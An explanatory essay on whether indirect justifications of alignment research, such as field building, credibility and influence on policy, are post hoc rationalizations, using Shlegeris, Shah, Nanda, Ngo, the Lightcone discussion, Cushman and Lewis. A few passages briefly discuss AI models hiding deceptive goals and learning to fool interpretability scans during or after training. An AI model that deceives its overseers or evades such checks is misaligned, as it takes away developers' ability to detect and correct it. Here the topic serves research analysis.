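# Indirect impact claims as post hoc rationalization of alignment research

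## How alignment research is justified, and the charge against indirect justifications

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including future systems more capable than today's. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) defines as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Researchers often justify a project by benefits other than solving a technical problem, such as training people, making the field respectable, or informing policy. Critics answer that some of these justifications are post hoc rationalizations, which are, roughly, reasons a researcher supplies after choosing the work on other grounds.

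A research agenda is a series of research projects with a common aim and method. A theory of change, also called a theory of impact, is a stated chain of steps by which the backers of a piece of work expect it to make the world better. Unlearning, an agenda on removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, has a short one. In Arb Research's summary, a model may pick up dangerous knowledge in training, of virology or hacking for instance, and developers can make the model safer by erasing that knowledge afterwards, which is cheaper than retraining. Other theories of change consist mostly of assumptions. Most large AI companies practise what Arb's review calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by correcting its outputs. Its theory of change assumes, among many other things, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice,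 and that training for wanted behaviour also prevents unwanted behaviour.

Researchers can measure what a method does to a present-day model, but not yet what it will do to the systems that worry them most, because nobody has built those systems. They usually substitute a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability, which takes its feedback from such tasks, as an agenda of some 30 to 60 full-time researchers. They build light tools for tasks such as detecting a hidden goal in a model, and check whether the tools work. Even if a tool works, it may not detect a hidden goal in a more capable model. It is also hard to show that a project made AI safer, because that requires comparing the actual world with one in which nobody did the project, which no one can observe.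 People therefore rely on the quality of arguments to judge the effects of alignment research, where in other fields they would rely on data.

### The direct route and three indirect ones

Alignment research has a direct impact when it produces a method that developers use to make their systems safer. It can also have an indirect impact through its effects on people, reputation, policy or strategy, which do not depend on developers using the method.

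Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, gave an unusually explicit version of the direct case. Shlegeris was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, and was talking to students at Stanford. A crux is a belief whose falsity would change one's decision, and he named five, each with a rough probability that assumed the ones before it:

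- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what a reasonably smart person can, would transform the world if it were cheap (95%).
- It may come fairly soon, and before any other technology of that size (60%).
- People can do good by thinking about the problem ahead of time (70%).
- Developers might put good alignment solutions to use (70%).
- His own research was of the useful kind (50%).

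The product is about 14%, which he noted was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. The numbers are guesses, but this form of argument is useful because anyone who disagrees can say which step is weak, and because the case for doing his research would fail if it turned out to be the wrong kind.

Shlegeris added field building almost apologetically, as one of what he called "lame meta reasons". If safety research done now is worth a tenth of what the same effort will be worth in the last five years before AGI, it would make sense to have a large field ready for those years, and the people in it need something to work on in the meantime. A student objected that a movement that starts too early may fizzle and be harder to restart. Shlegeris agreed that this was a real worry and gave the example of his own employer, MIRI, which some people blamed for "being crazy on the internet"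 and so putting respectable machine-learning researchers off the subject. Indirect effects can therefore be harmful, and harmful effects are no easier to measure than beneficial ones.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, set out a different case in a comment under the talk, which people in the field were still quoting in 2023. He cared about solving the technical problem but counted three other sources of impact as well:

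- Field building. Research done now trains people who can find solutions later, when there is more evidence about what powerful AI looks like.
- Credibility building. A solution is worthless if the people who build AI ignore it, and research done now helps make the safety field the one they turn to.
- Influencing AI strategy. Technical work can change the odds that someone deploys an unsafe system. If it becomes clearer which systems are risky, fewer people will build those, even with the alignment problem unsolved.

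Shah himself concluded that he shared the first two of Shlegeris's cruxes but not the last three. His reasons for doing research would still hold if he discovered that the research itself would never solve anything. This is a real advantage for someone unsure which technical approach will work, but it also removes the most obvious way to find out that a project was a mistake.

Shlegeris replied that Shah's routes were plausible and important, and that researchers should in any case think about which path they are going for. He also said in the discussion that many safety researchers expected to have an impact by building a strong research community, which he thought more likely than his own plan to affect the world fifty years out. He said this was partly why they tended to do different research from his. That counts against suspecting all indirect claims of being post hoc, because if the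 hope of building a field changes which problems a person picks, it was one of the reasons for picking them.

### Nineteen reasons to look inside a model

The fullest early list of routes is for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why this work reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table sorts these arguments by route, which Nanda did not do, and gives in brackets each one's rank when a small discussion group rated the list.

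| Route | Items on Nanda's list, with their place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Direct | speeding up other alignment research (1); auditing for deception (2); auditing a finished model (3); informed oversight (5); intervening on training (6); improving human feedback (8); training AIs to interpret other AIs (9); eliciting what a model knows but does not report (10); building interpretability tools into the training objective (13); learning a skill from a model instead of deploying it (17) |
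| Partly direct, partly indirect | evidence for or against threat models (4); predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden jumps in capability (11) |
| Indirect | setting norms for companies (12); a culture of understanding models better (14); a culture that notices how little anyone understands (16); enabling regulation (18); helping developers trust one another and cooperate (19) |
| None stated | asking whether a theory of impact is needed (15) |

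All five plainly indirect items landed in the lower half. This is weak evidence, since the group was small and Nanda called the ratings off-the-cuff and warned readers not to take them seriously, but it suggests that these people did not think of interpretability mainly as a way to influence regulators or change a culture. The fourth-place item, finding a real model that looks aligned but is not, complicates this a little. It would help technical work, but Nanda also lists two social uses for it, convincing sceptics that the problem exists and coordinating a slowdown if the problem proves very hard.

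The indirect items also differ in how much they depend on the research succeeding. A regulator can require companies to audit their models with interpretability tools only if the tools work, so that benefit is lost along with the direct ones if the research fails. The second cultural item depends much less on success. If machine-learning researchers come to expect an account of how a model works, they will notice when one is missing, and poor results might make its absence more noticeable.

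A researcher's theory of change can matter a good deal for what they build. In the discussion group, Nanda favoured using interpretability to check a model after training. He doubted that the tools would survive use during training, where the pressure to score well might teach the model to fool them. He thought a model checked only after training would get no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so even a skilled deceiver would not know what to hide. Others favoured using the tools throughout training, which could steer the process away from deceptive models before a skilled one arose. They argued that a model that expected a scan after training might learn to keep its deceptive moments free of anything recognisable. Researchers on opposite sides of this argument have reason to build different tools.

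People often do the same work for different reasons. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) came out of a workshop session in which the organiser asked AI researchers which routes to impact excited them about research on model internals. Three safety researchers who gave feedback beforehand each named a different favourite: testing threat models, editing models, and auditing. The organiser was surprised by the diversity. The write-up assesses each route by how complete an understanding it needs and whether looking inside the model is essential to it, which helps show whether the route fits the project it is meant to justify. It also separates direct impact stories from safety gained "via a byproduct" of the work. It lists communicating AI risk as a separate route, with the caveat that the effect could be good or bad, since progress in interpretability might give people a false sense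 of security.

One of Nanda's 19 theories of impact differs in kind from the rest. Under the heading "Epistemic learned helplessness" he asks, "do we even need a theory of impact?", and wonders in what world understanding an opaque system would not help. He takes a similar attitude in a later review of the post, where he goes back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science. He prefers having several theories in mind to reasoning backwards from a single fragile one. This is a defensible way to plan under uncertainty, and it also means that a researcher whose favourite theory fails has others available.

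### The charge

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo based an accusation on that abundance of routes. Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was writing about how alignment researchers had helped to speed up AI. He argued that there are so many ways the future could go, and so many ways the past could have gone had someone not intervened, that it is easy to find some scenario in which a given line of research matters. Outside incentives such as money or prestige, or simply a strong wish to have an impact, can then lead a person to "focus on the possibilities which suit you best". The objection is to why the person chose the scenario, which may still be possible.

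Most of Ngo's examples are not about field building or policy. One is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet and that he calls the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo recalls that WebGPT was justified as alignment work on the direct grounds that models able to look things up would be more honest, and that this drew in several researchers who cared about alignment. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls arguing at the time that this was not a good theory of impact. The charge of post hoc rationalization therefore covers any defence of research by its distant consequences, including the "compute overhang" argument that building AI sooner makes later progress less abrupt. Indirect claims are more exposed to the charge only because they usually depend on how other people will behave, which leaves more room for convenient assumptions.

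Ngo has a stake in this dispute. He was working on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment, and said he wrote the series partly to persuade talented people to do more foundational research. He did not take people's word for their motives, but tried to reconstruct how fear and deference had distorted their thinking and his own. This method depends heavily on the judgment of the person using it. Readers also produced evidence against one of his examples, a claim that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an important paper, and he retracted it.

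Replies under Ngo's essay dispute his diagnosis. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, agreed that many distortions affect people's reasoning about impact and added another, that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of refraining. But he thought most of the reasons that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given for his earlier work at OpenAI were still sound, and he wanted a careful account of the benefits before accepting that the work had done harm. Ngo answered that such an account would depend on counterfactuals nobody can reliably evaluate. Another commenter thought that differing assumptions explained more than motivated reasoning did, since someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment work themselves will worry less about speeding up AI.

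These replies expose a gap in the general charge. Researchers can always find a scenario in which their work helps, so rationalization is easy, but this doesn't tell us whether a given researcher has done it. A critic can also search the same range of futures for one in which the research does harm.

In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student named Hanna notices that a small language model adds numbers correctly when they appear as digits but fails when they appear as words. Curious, she spends eight months tracing the cause inside the model. She then applies for a grant and has to explain on the form how her work reduces risk from advanced AI. She writes that regulators will need to know when a skill measured in one format carries over to another, and that her findings can inform testing standards. She believes this, and it may well be true. But she had not thought about regulators before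 she saw the form, and she would have run the same experiments in the same way if regulators did not exist.

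## What makes a justification a post hoc rationalization

Hanna's answer on the grant form does not describe how she came to do the work. The Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. In his example, a man shoots someone and concludes from this that the victim must have been a threat. Research needs a narrower definition, because researchers often notice a benefit late without misleading anybody about it. A justification for a piece of research is a post hoc rationalization if four conditions hold:

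- The researcher chose the work for some reason, R.
- The researcher attached a different benefit, C, after already favouring the work.
- The researcher sincerely presents C as the reason for the choice.
- The researcher would have made the same choice while believing C to be false.

R can be anything that motivated the researcher, including curiosity, a supervisor's suggestion, or an available dataset. C is an indirect benefit in most of the cases that critics of alignment research complain about, but it can also be a direct one. The last condition concerns what the researcher believed, because belief in a benefit can guide a choice even if the benefit turns out not to exist.

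Hanna took on the project out of curiosity, but on the form she cited its help to regulators. That answer was not a rationalization, because the question was about her results, not her motives. It becomes one when she tells a colleague, or herself, that she took on the project to help regulators.

### What each condition rules out

Changing one detail of Hanna's story at a time shows why the definition needs all four parts. Suppose she knows that curiosity drove her, but lies and says it was regulators because funders like to hear about regulators. The funder ends up with the same false belief as if she had rationalized, but a liar knows her real motive and could tell it to someone she trusted. A person who rationalizes has lost track of her real motive, so asking her in confidence won't help much.

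Now suppose she adds a clause saying that the failure puzzled her, and writes that her findings may also help people who draw up testing standards. She thought of the standards late and they played no part in her choice, but this isn't a post hoc rationalization because she presents them as a by-product of the work, not as her reason for doing it.

The same goes for judging finished work. If a funder finds after five years that regulators used Hanna's results, that benefit counts in full, even though nobody foresaw it. The funder would be wrong only to treat the benefit as proof of Hanna's foresight and fund her next project for that reason.

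People can also have several motives at once. Suppose Hanna had regulators in mind from the first week, alongside her curiosity, and either motive would have been enough to get her started. She would have made the same choice even if she had believed that regulators had no use for the work, but regulators were still one of her reasons. Without the condition about timing, the definition would wrongly apply to anyone who had two sufficient reasons for a choice. Shah, who listed three indirect sources of impact next to the technical one, could perhaps have lost any of the four and carried on, without any of them being a pretence.

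In another version, Hanna is bored after six months and about to give up, but she continues because a colleague tells her what regulators need. C came late, but she would have stopped without it. A long project involves many choices, so anyone who accuses her of rationalizing has to say which choice they mean. Hanna continued because of regulators' needs, and she would be rationalizing only if she gave them as her reason for starting. If she acknowledges the change, it may be an honest revision, but an outsider would need evidence of how her reasons changed over time to tell revision from rationalization.

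In a reply published with Cushman's article, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel point out that people also rationalize before they act. In their example, a cashier accidentally hands Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that someone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week anyway, and she keeps the money. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched a stranger do the same. Dana made her excuse before she kept the money but after she wanted to keep it. The definition therefore dates C relative to when the researcher came to favour the work, not when the work began. A researcher can come to favour a project, then find a story about its impact, and only then start work.

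### The counterfactual test

The condition that the choice would have been the same without C is the most useful in practice, because people can look for evidence about it. In the terms Shlegeris used for his own reasons, it means C was not a crux.

Psychologists can run this test on groups by changing the fact that people cite as their reason and seeing whether their judgement changes. Dahl and Waltzer, who also replied to Cushman, describe interviews about pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study, 81% of people said this would be wrong, and nearly half of them explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In the second study, the interviewers said that the victim had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought it wrong to push him. The victim's innocence was therefore a real reason for many of these people, rather than a justification they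 added to an opinion that was already fixed.

Nobody can rerun a single researcher's choice like this, so a critic has to look at the details of the work. Hanna studied one small model and a skill that interested her because the model failed at it in an odd way. If she had set out to inform testing standards, she would probably have chosen skills that regulators worry about and checked several widely used models. The test also works on smaller decisions, such as when to stop or where to publish. A benefit that had no influence on whether someone did a project may still have shaped how they did it, and would then be part of the reason for those decisions.

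Asking the researcher is easier but less reliable, because experiments on self-knowledge suggest that people often infer their own reasons much as an observer would.

Removing only C can give the wrong result, because the person may replace it with another justification. Ellis and Schwitzgebel note that Dana might have returned the money if she hadn't found a passable excuse. Some researchers may similarly need a story about impact before they let themselves begin. If regulators turned out to have no interest in Hanna's findings, she might say instead that the project trains students. She would then have needed some story, but no particular benefit would have guided her. A fair test therefore has to remove C together with its obvious substitutes, which is hard in alignment research because there are so many theories of impact.

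### Work done to make alignment "seem legit"

A 2023 dispute is a harder case for the definition than Hanna's. Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had closed a Berkeley office for people working on catastrophic risks and related causes. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace published their internal messages about the decision as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). In one message, Habryka wrote that a substantial fraction of people doing alignment research were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". He thought this made good people feel deceived and led people to argue about the secondary effects of research when they should have been asking whether it was true and useful. A commenter gave examples of what the phrase might cover, such as funding professors who frame their work as alignment, or omitting from papers the worry that AI could kill everyone.

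Thomas Larsen, who also worked in the field, replied that most alignment work seemed to be aimed simply at making progress. Shah, who by then worked at the AI company DeepMind, gave figures for the safety teams there. Their estimates of how much alignment work aims at legitimacy look wildly inconsistent because they are percentages of different totals.

| Who | Estimate | Share of what | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
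| Habryka | about 70% | funding and full-time people | the field, broadly drawn |
| Larsen | 10–20% | the field, sorted mostly by organisation | the field, probably drawn more narrowly |
| Shah | about 10%, and 20% during an earlier project | effort | two DeepMind safety teams |
| Shah | more than 10%, less than 50% | motivation | the DeepMind safety teams |

Habryka was thinking of people in many parts of academia, and of applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker he worked for. He also discussed Anthropic staff who build AI models, which he thought they did largely to gain influence over other AI companies. Another commenter suspected that Larsen was leaving out many of these people, and guessed that this explained 10 to 30% of the gap between Larsen and Habryka.

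Habryka also insisted that he was talking about motives rather than hours. In a hypothetical team of ten, everyone might spend 90% of their time on technical experiments and 10% on demonstrations for sceptical colleagues. If six of the ten took the job mainly to get those colleagues to take the problem seriously, legitimacy accounts for 10% of the team's effort but is the main motive for 60% of its members.

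Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Habryka thought most of the motivation in the DeepMind teams was of this kind, while Shah put it below half. Habryka relied partly on his memory of Shah telling him that nearly everyone's work there was about convincing others. Shah thought he had probably said this about himself and his collaborators during a project on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. He readily agreed that they had collected examples of this mainly to make alignment legitimate. Habryka accepted that he might have misunderstood.

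Shah suspected that the real disagreement with Habryka was over whether DeepMind's empirical projects were useful, and expected Habryka to consider them basically useless. If so, critics should be careful, because someone who thinks a project has no technical value will naturally look for another motive behind it, when the researchers may just disagree about its value or be mistaken.

Habryka's complaint is nearly the reverse of the usual charge. He thought the indirect aim was real, but that people often presented it as an attempt to make direct progress. R would then be legitimacy, and C would be the technical benefit. If he was right about most of the field, most researchers who say they are building credibility are giving their actual reason. His experience as a grant-maker also suggests this. He recalled that legitimacy was the main plan of many people he had helped to fund, and the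 most common reason he saw for doing a doctorate. If an applicant described that plan to a funder before doing the work, it was not a justification added afterward.

The dates also support Shah. He listed credibility building among his reasons in a comment on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, which appeared in February 2020, and he joined DeepMind late that year. When he later said that a DeepMind project had been meant to build credibility, he was naming an aim he had already published. This is good evidence against calling the benefit post hoc, but it isn't conclusive. The 2020 comment was general and did not mention the project, and a person with a broad enough list of aims can fit almost any project to one of them.

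The same 2023 discussion contains better evidence that Shah does not habitually justify failed work by its indirect benefits. He described some of his older papers as having solved the wrong problem, because he had misjudged what the problem was. He could easily have said that they had at least helped to make the field respectable, but he wrote that he would not endorse that account, because at the time he had been trying to solve the problem as he saw it.

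One participant thought the phrase "seem legit" conflated two aims. Some people want to explain to other AI researchers why alignment matters, while others want the subject to have high status so that they can feel safe in their careers and important among their friends. Habryka had meant to include the first aim, which he considered reasonable for some people, but he thought it was very easy to slip into the second. Because the two aims can produce identical papers, telling them apart would require knowing whether the researcher would still do the work if it persuaded people but did nothing for their own standing.

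### A rationalized claim may still be true

Even if a critic shows that all four conditions hold for Hanna, regulators may still need her findings. Concluding from those conditions that regulators don't need them would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Gregory Lewis made this point about biased advocates in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), writing that one of them "could be biased and right".

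Lewis still thought that bias mattered. He compared it to hearing a Christian apologist explain why the evidence favours the existence of God. She has probably selected her evidence, so a listener who finds her persuasive should trust that impression less than if the speaker were neutral. How much less depends on how likely she would have been to say the same thing if her conclusion were false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into numbers. Say there is a 0.2 chance that some indirect benefit is real. An advocate would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. The chance that it is real, given that the advocate asserts it, is

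(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

A neutral judge might claim the benefit with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. By the same calculation, the probability that the benefit is real, given the judge's claim, is 0.14 / 0.22, or about 0.64. The table also shows this probability if each of them looks into the question and does not claim the benefit.

| Speaker | Asserts it if real | Asserts it if not real | Chance it is real after an assertion | Chance it is real after no assertion |
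|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Neutral judge | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. How far a claim should move the estimate depends on the probability that someone would assert the benefit if it were real, divided by the probability that they would assert it if it were not. This ratio is 1.5 for the advocate and 7 for the judge. If an advocate would assert the benefit either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.2. Discovering that a claim is a rationalization is therefore a reason to return to the prior estimate, but not a reason to think the claim is false. An advocate's silence is quite informative, because if even the people who would gain from claiming a benefit do not claim it, the benefit probably does not exist.

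Counting advocates can mislead when they did not reach their views independently. Ten independent advocates, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise the estimate from 0.2 to about 0.94. But researchers who read the same posts and apply to the same funders are not independent, and ten of them repeating one argument may deserve little more weight than one.

The discount applies to the advocate's word, so it matters less when she offers evidence that others can check. If Hanna produces a letter from a standards body asking for her data, a reader can judge the letter itself. Lewis gives other reasons to keep listening to someone who seems biased, including that the suspicion may be wrong and that partisans often have useful information. He allows that ignoring partisans altogether is sometimes sensible, because time is short and the degree of bias is hard to estimate. Someone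 accused of bias can also easily make the same accusation in return, and a person who says their commitment came after an honest assessment may be right but unable to prove it.

### Whether rationalizing can be useful

Cushman goes further and argues that rationalization is often a good way to learn. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the resulting behaviour tends to be sensible even when the person cannot explain it. When people ask what would have made an action reasonable and adopt the answer, they can turn this hidden know-how into beliefs they can reason with. He calls the result a "useful fiction". The belief did not cause the action, but it is often true.

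His formal version is also an application of Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires).

The probability of a set of beliefs and desires, given an action, is proportional to how well they would explain the action multiplied by how plausible they were beforehand. If someone instinctively recoils from a snake, a belief that snakes bite would explain her recoil, and so would a belief that they shoot crossbows, but only the first fits what she already knows about animals. Rationalizing well therefore means looking for an explanation that is also plausible on other grounds.

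Applied to research, this argument would defend taste. An experienced scientist may be drawn to a problem because it resembles others that proved fruitful, without being able to explain the attraction. When she later works out why the problem matters, she may find a good reason that her habits had reflected all along. In his response to critics, Cushman cites a similar result for a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Some people correctly intuit that the ball costs five cents, but can explain why only after further thought.

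The comparison with indirect impact becomes weak here, though, because anyone can check the answer to the puzzle. In another of the published replies, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argue that experience makes habits trustworthy only where people get frequent feedback. A commuter who drives to work every day soon learns the way, but someone saving for retirement makes a few large decisions, finds out decades later whether they were good, and may stay overconfident after years of poor returns. Alignment researchers get quick feedback on whether an experiment runs and whether a conference accepts the paper, and almost none on whether a project made a catastrophe less likely. Their taste may be an excellent guide to publishable problems, but it gives little support to a story about how the work will influence regulators, because they didn't develop that taste by learning how regulators respond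 to research.

Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that rationalization mainly serves to protect a person's reputation. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to rationalize what they had done in private. In another study, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick compromise options and Americans less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. If this is right, the benefits that researchers claim for their work will reflect what funders and colleagues currently accept more than they reflect the work itself. But Altay and Mercier also think rationalization can be useful, because someone who gives a reason in public commits themselves to it and loses face if they later ignore it. So a claimed benefit that had no influence on one project can influence the next.

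In his response, Cushman distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which makes a person's conduct look good and generally worsens their reasoning, from the kind he defends, which generally improves it. He grants that the evidence for the self-serving kind is much better, and that how often the other kind occurs is still an open question. He expects standard experiments to underestimate how often it occurs, because they trick people into arbitrary choices they can't learn anything from.

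His defence also does not answer the charge against a rationalized justification, because the person's account of why they acted is still false even when rationalization works as he hopes. They have instead learned what facts would have made the action worth doing. For Hanna, one such fact could be the need of regulators, and she can find out whether it is real by asking someone who writes testing standards. If it is, she can choose the next skill to study with regulators in mind.

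## When one project is said to be best for two different purposes

An outsider rarely learns how a researcher's reasons developed, but can still ask how likely the researcher's claim was to be true in the first place. Lewis's 2016 essay, *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, is about cases where an option somebody chose as best for one purpose is supposedly also best for a quite different one. Such claims are usually false. In Lewis's example, Oliver has been arguing that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor tells him that she mainly cares about human welfare, he answers that giving to the opera is best for that too.

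The equivalent in alignment would be a researcher who picks a project as the most likely to produce a safety method, then says it is also the best way to train new researchers when colleagues doubt the method. A commenter on Lewis's essay gave a larger example, the claim that building massive language models is both a good way to make AI more capable and the best thing for alignment.

### The argument step by step

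Lewis's argument has three premises:

1. Two different merits usually go together only loosely.
2. When they go together loosely, the option that is best by one is seldom best by the other.
3. People with a prior commitment to an option are quite likely to claim that it is best by both, even when it isn't.

He concludes that prior commitment explains most such claims better than a real coincidence does.

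Lewis illustrates the first premise with running and throwing. Fit people tend to be good at both, so running speed predicts throwing distance, but only weakly. He gives two reasons for the second premise. One is that people at the very top often gain in one respect by giving up another, as elite athletes do when they train for a single event. The other is chance, which he explained in an earlier essay, *Why the tails come apart* (2014).

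In that essay's example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. (A standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) Only about 2% of people are two or more standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so probably none of the ten are, but about 11 of the 500 will be. The two scores of each of those 11 add up to at least five, compared with four for someone in the top ten with average conscientiousness. The richest person is therefore probably not the most intelligent, although intelligence always helps.

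### How often one project wins twice

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects, A and B, each with a direct merit and a training merit. Assume that the two merits follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation r. If r is 0, the merits are unrelated, and if r is 1, they rise and fall together exactly.

The same project wins on both merits if A's lead over B has the same sign for each, whether positive or negative. These two leads also have a correlation of r. They behave like the readings of a randomly pointing arrow along two axes, set at an angle θ for which cos θ = r. The readings have opposite signs only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, which together make up θ/π of the circle. So

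P(same project wins on both) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At r = 0.5, the probability that the better of two projects for one purpose is also better for another is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 0.67. Even with no correlation it is 0.5, so it is unsurprising when one project is better for both.

Most researchers have more than two options. If there are 20 projects and the two merits are unrelated, the project with the most direct merit has a 1 in 20 chance of also being best for training. Correlated merits have no formula as simple as this, but the essayist Gwern ran simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The table combines his results with the exact values for unrelated merits.

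| Projects to choose from | Chance of a double winner, r = 0 | Chance of a double winner, r = 0.25 | Correlation needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

These figures support the second premise but not the third, which depends on how often people exaggerate. Imagine 100 researchers who have each picked the best of 20 projects for direct merit, with a correlation of 0.25. About 11 will also have picked the best project for training. If those 11 say so, and 30 of the other 89 say the same because they are attached to their projects, only 11 of the 41 claims are true, or 27%. If two of the 89 exaggerated instead of 30, 85% of the claims would be true. Lewis thinks that exaggeration is common, especially among people with earlier commitments, but he relies on examples rather than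 a measured rate.

People can also make a false claim of this kind without being biased. If a researcher knows nothing about the training value of 20 projects except that good science probably helps, her best guess at the most useful one for training is the one with the best science. Lewis accepts this reasoning but adds that the guess will very probably be wrong, and that people can usually assess the second merit, here training value, directly instead.

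### When a coincidence is less surprising

Lewis lists three conditions that make one project more likely to be best for both purposes: few options, a strong correlation between the two purposes, and heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively common.

If the only options were giving to the opera and punching people in the face, he writes, the opera would win by many standards. Similarly, a doctoral student whose supervisor offers two projects can reasonably say that one of them is better for both purposes. It would take much more to show that it is the best project in the field. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) describes uncertainty about technical research directions as a partial bottleneck on making AI reliable and secure, so it is hard to say which project is best for even one purpose.

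How strongly two merits are correlated depends on which merits they are. The best runner over 100 metres could easily be the best over 200 as well, but it would be surprising if she also threw the discus furthest. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten areas of AI research on how much they help to prevent risks on the scale of human extinction, and separately on how much a researcher worried about those risks would learn from them. Interpretability and accountability shared the top score for helpfulness, 8 out of 10, but accountability had the lowest score for educational value, 3. Agent foundations had the highest educational score, 8, but scored only 3 for helpfulness. Across all ten areas, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.11. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and what a researcher learns from an area is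 only part of what people mean by field building, but the scores fit Lewis's first premise well.

The correlation may be lower still among projects that already have funding. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* mentions that maths and verbal test scores rise together in the whole population but are negatively correlated within a school, because schools tend to select pupils with similar totals. Funders who look at a project's total value would have the same effect, since they would support a project that was weak in either its technical case or its training only if it was strong in the other.

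Heavy tails are a more complicated condition than Lewis suggests. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, studied questions such as whether several weather stations have their heaviest rain on the same day. For n projects with two merits, X and Y, their formula becomes

P(double winner) = n × E[F(X, Y)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E stands for the average over projects and F(X, Y) is the probability that another project is worse on both merits. This depends only on how the merits are linked, and not on how either is distributed by itself. Stretching the scale of training merit so that the top project scores a thousand instead of ten does not change which project is top.

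Heavy tails make one project more likely to be best for both purposes only if the two merits share a cause that is sometimes extreme. One huge storm, for example, can set the record at every weather station in a region. Similarly, one technical breakthrough might do more than anything else for safety and also attract the most students and impress the most sceptics. A researcher who expects a breakthrough therefore has a stronger case for claiming that her project is best for both purposes than one who expects a modest result, but she needs evidence that the breakthrough is coming.

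### Choosing as if the second purpose mattered

Lewis also applies his test within the cause that someone is defending. Some supporters of animal charities accept that the far future matters most, but say these charities are still the best cause because they spread concern for other species. If spreading concern were the charities' main value, supporters should look for the ones that spread it furthest. These would rarely be the ones that help animals most today, yet supporters usually recommend the same charities as before.

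A research group that says its main contribution is training people should likewise list the projects it could run and choose the one that trains people best. That project would probably have parts small enough for a beginner to finish, let beginners see quickly when a step had gone wrong, and teach methods that are useful elsewhere. The group would choose the people with the most to learn, even if others would finish sooner, and would keep track of what they did afterwards. It would also compare the project with running a course. If there were 20 possible projects and the correlation between direct merit and training value was 0.25, the current project, chosen for its direct merit, would have about a 1 in 9 chance of being the best for training.

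A group can lose a lot of training value if it picks a project for direct merit and doesn't choose again for training. The best of 20 normally distributed projects is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between direct merit and training value is r, the project chosen for direct merit is on average r times as far above the mean in training value, or 0.93 standard deviations if r is 0.5. In that case, a group that wanted to train people would give up half of what it could gain by choosing a project for training.

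Lewis noticed that people who defend an old commitment on new grounds often stop their argument early. They point to some benefit for the new purpose and add that pursuing it directly would be very speculative, but they don't show that their own indirect route is less speculative or better than other indirect routes. A researcher who says that training people is a surer bet than technical solutions needs to show both. Her students are fairly certain to learn something, but whether they will go on to prevent a catastrophe is about as speculative as the technical solution.

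Lewis makes an exception for outcomes that are very hard to estimate. If a group's guesses about training value are poor enough, it may find better training projects by picking the best science than by trying to pick them directly. That would justify keeping the same project, but the group still couldn't be very confident that it is the best one for training.

### Beliefs that change while the choice stays the same

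As a second warning sign, Lewis recommends that people check whether they have changed their mind about something important without changing the decisions that should depend on it. His main examples come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People who join it after choosing a career on other grounds often keep the career and then find reasons why it is the best one for them. Lewis included himself, since he had made such arguments for global poverty charities and doubted that his decision to stay in medicine was based on its merits.

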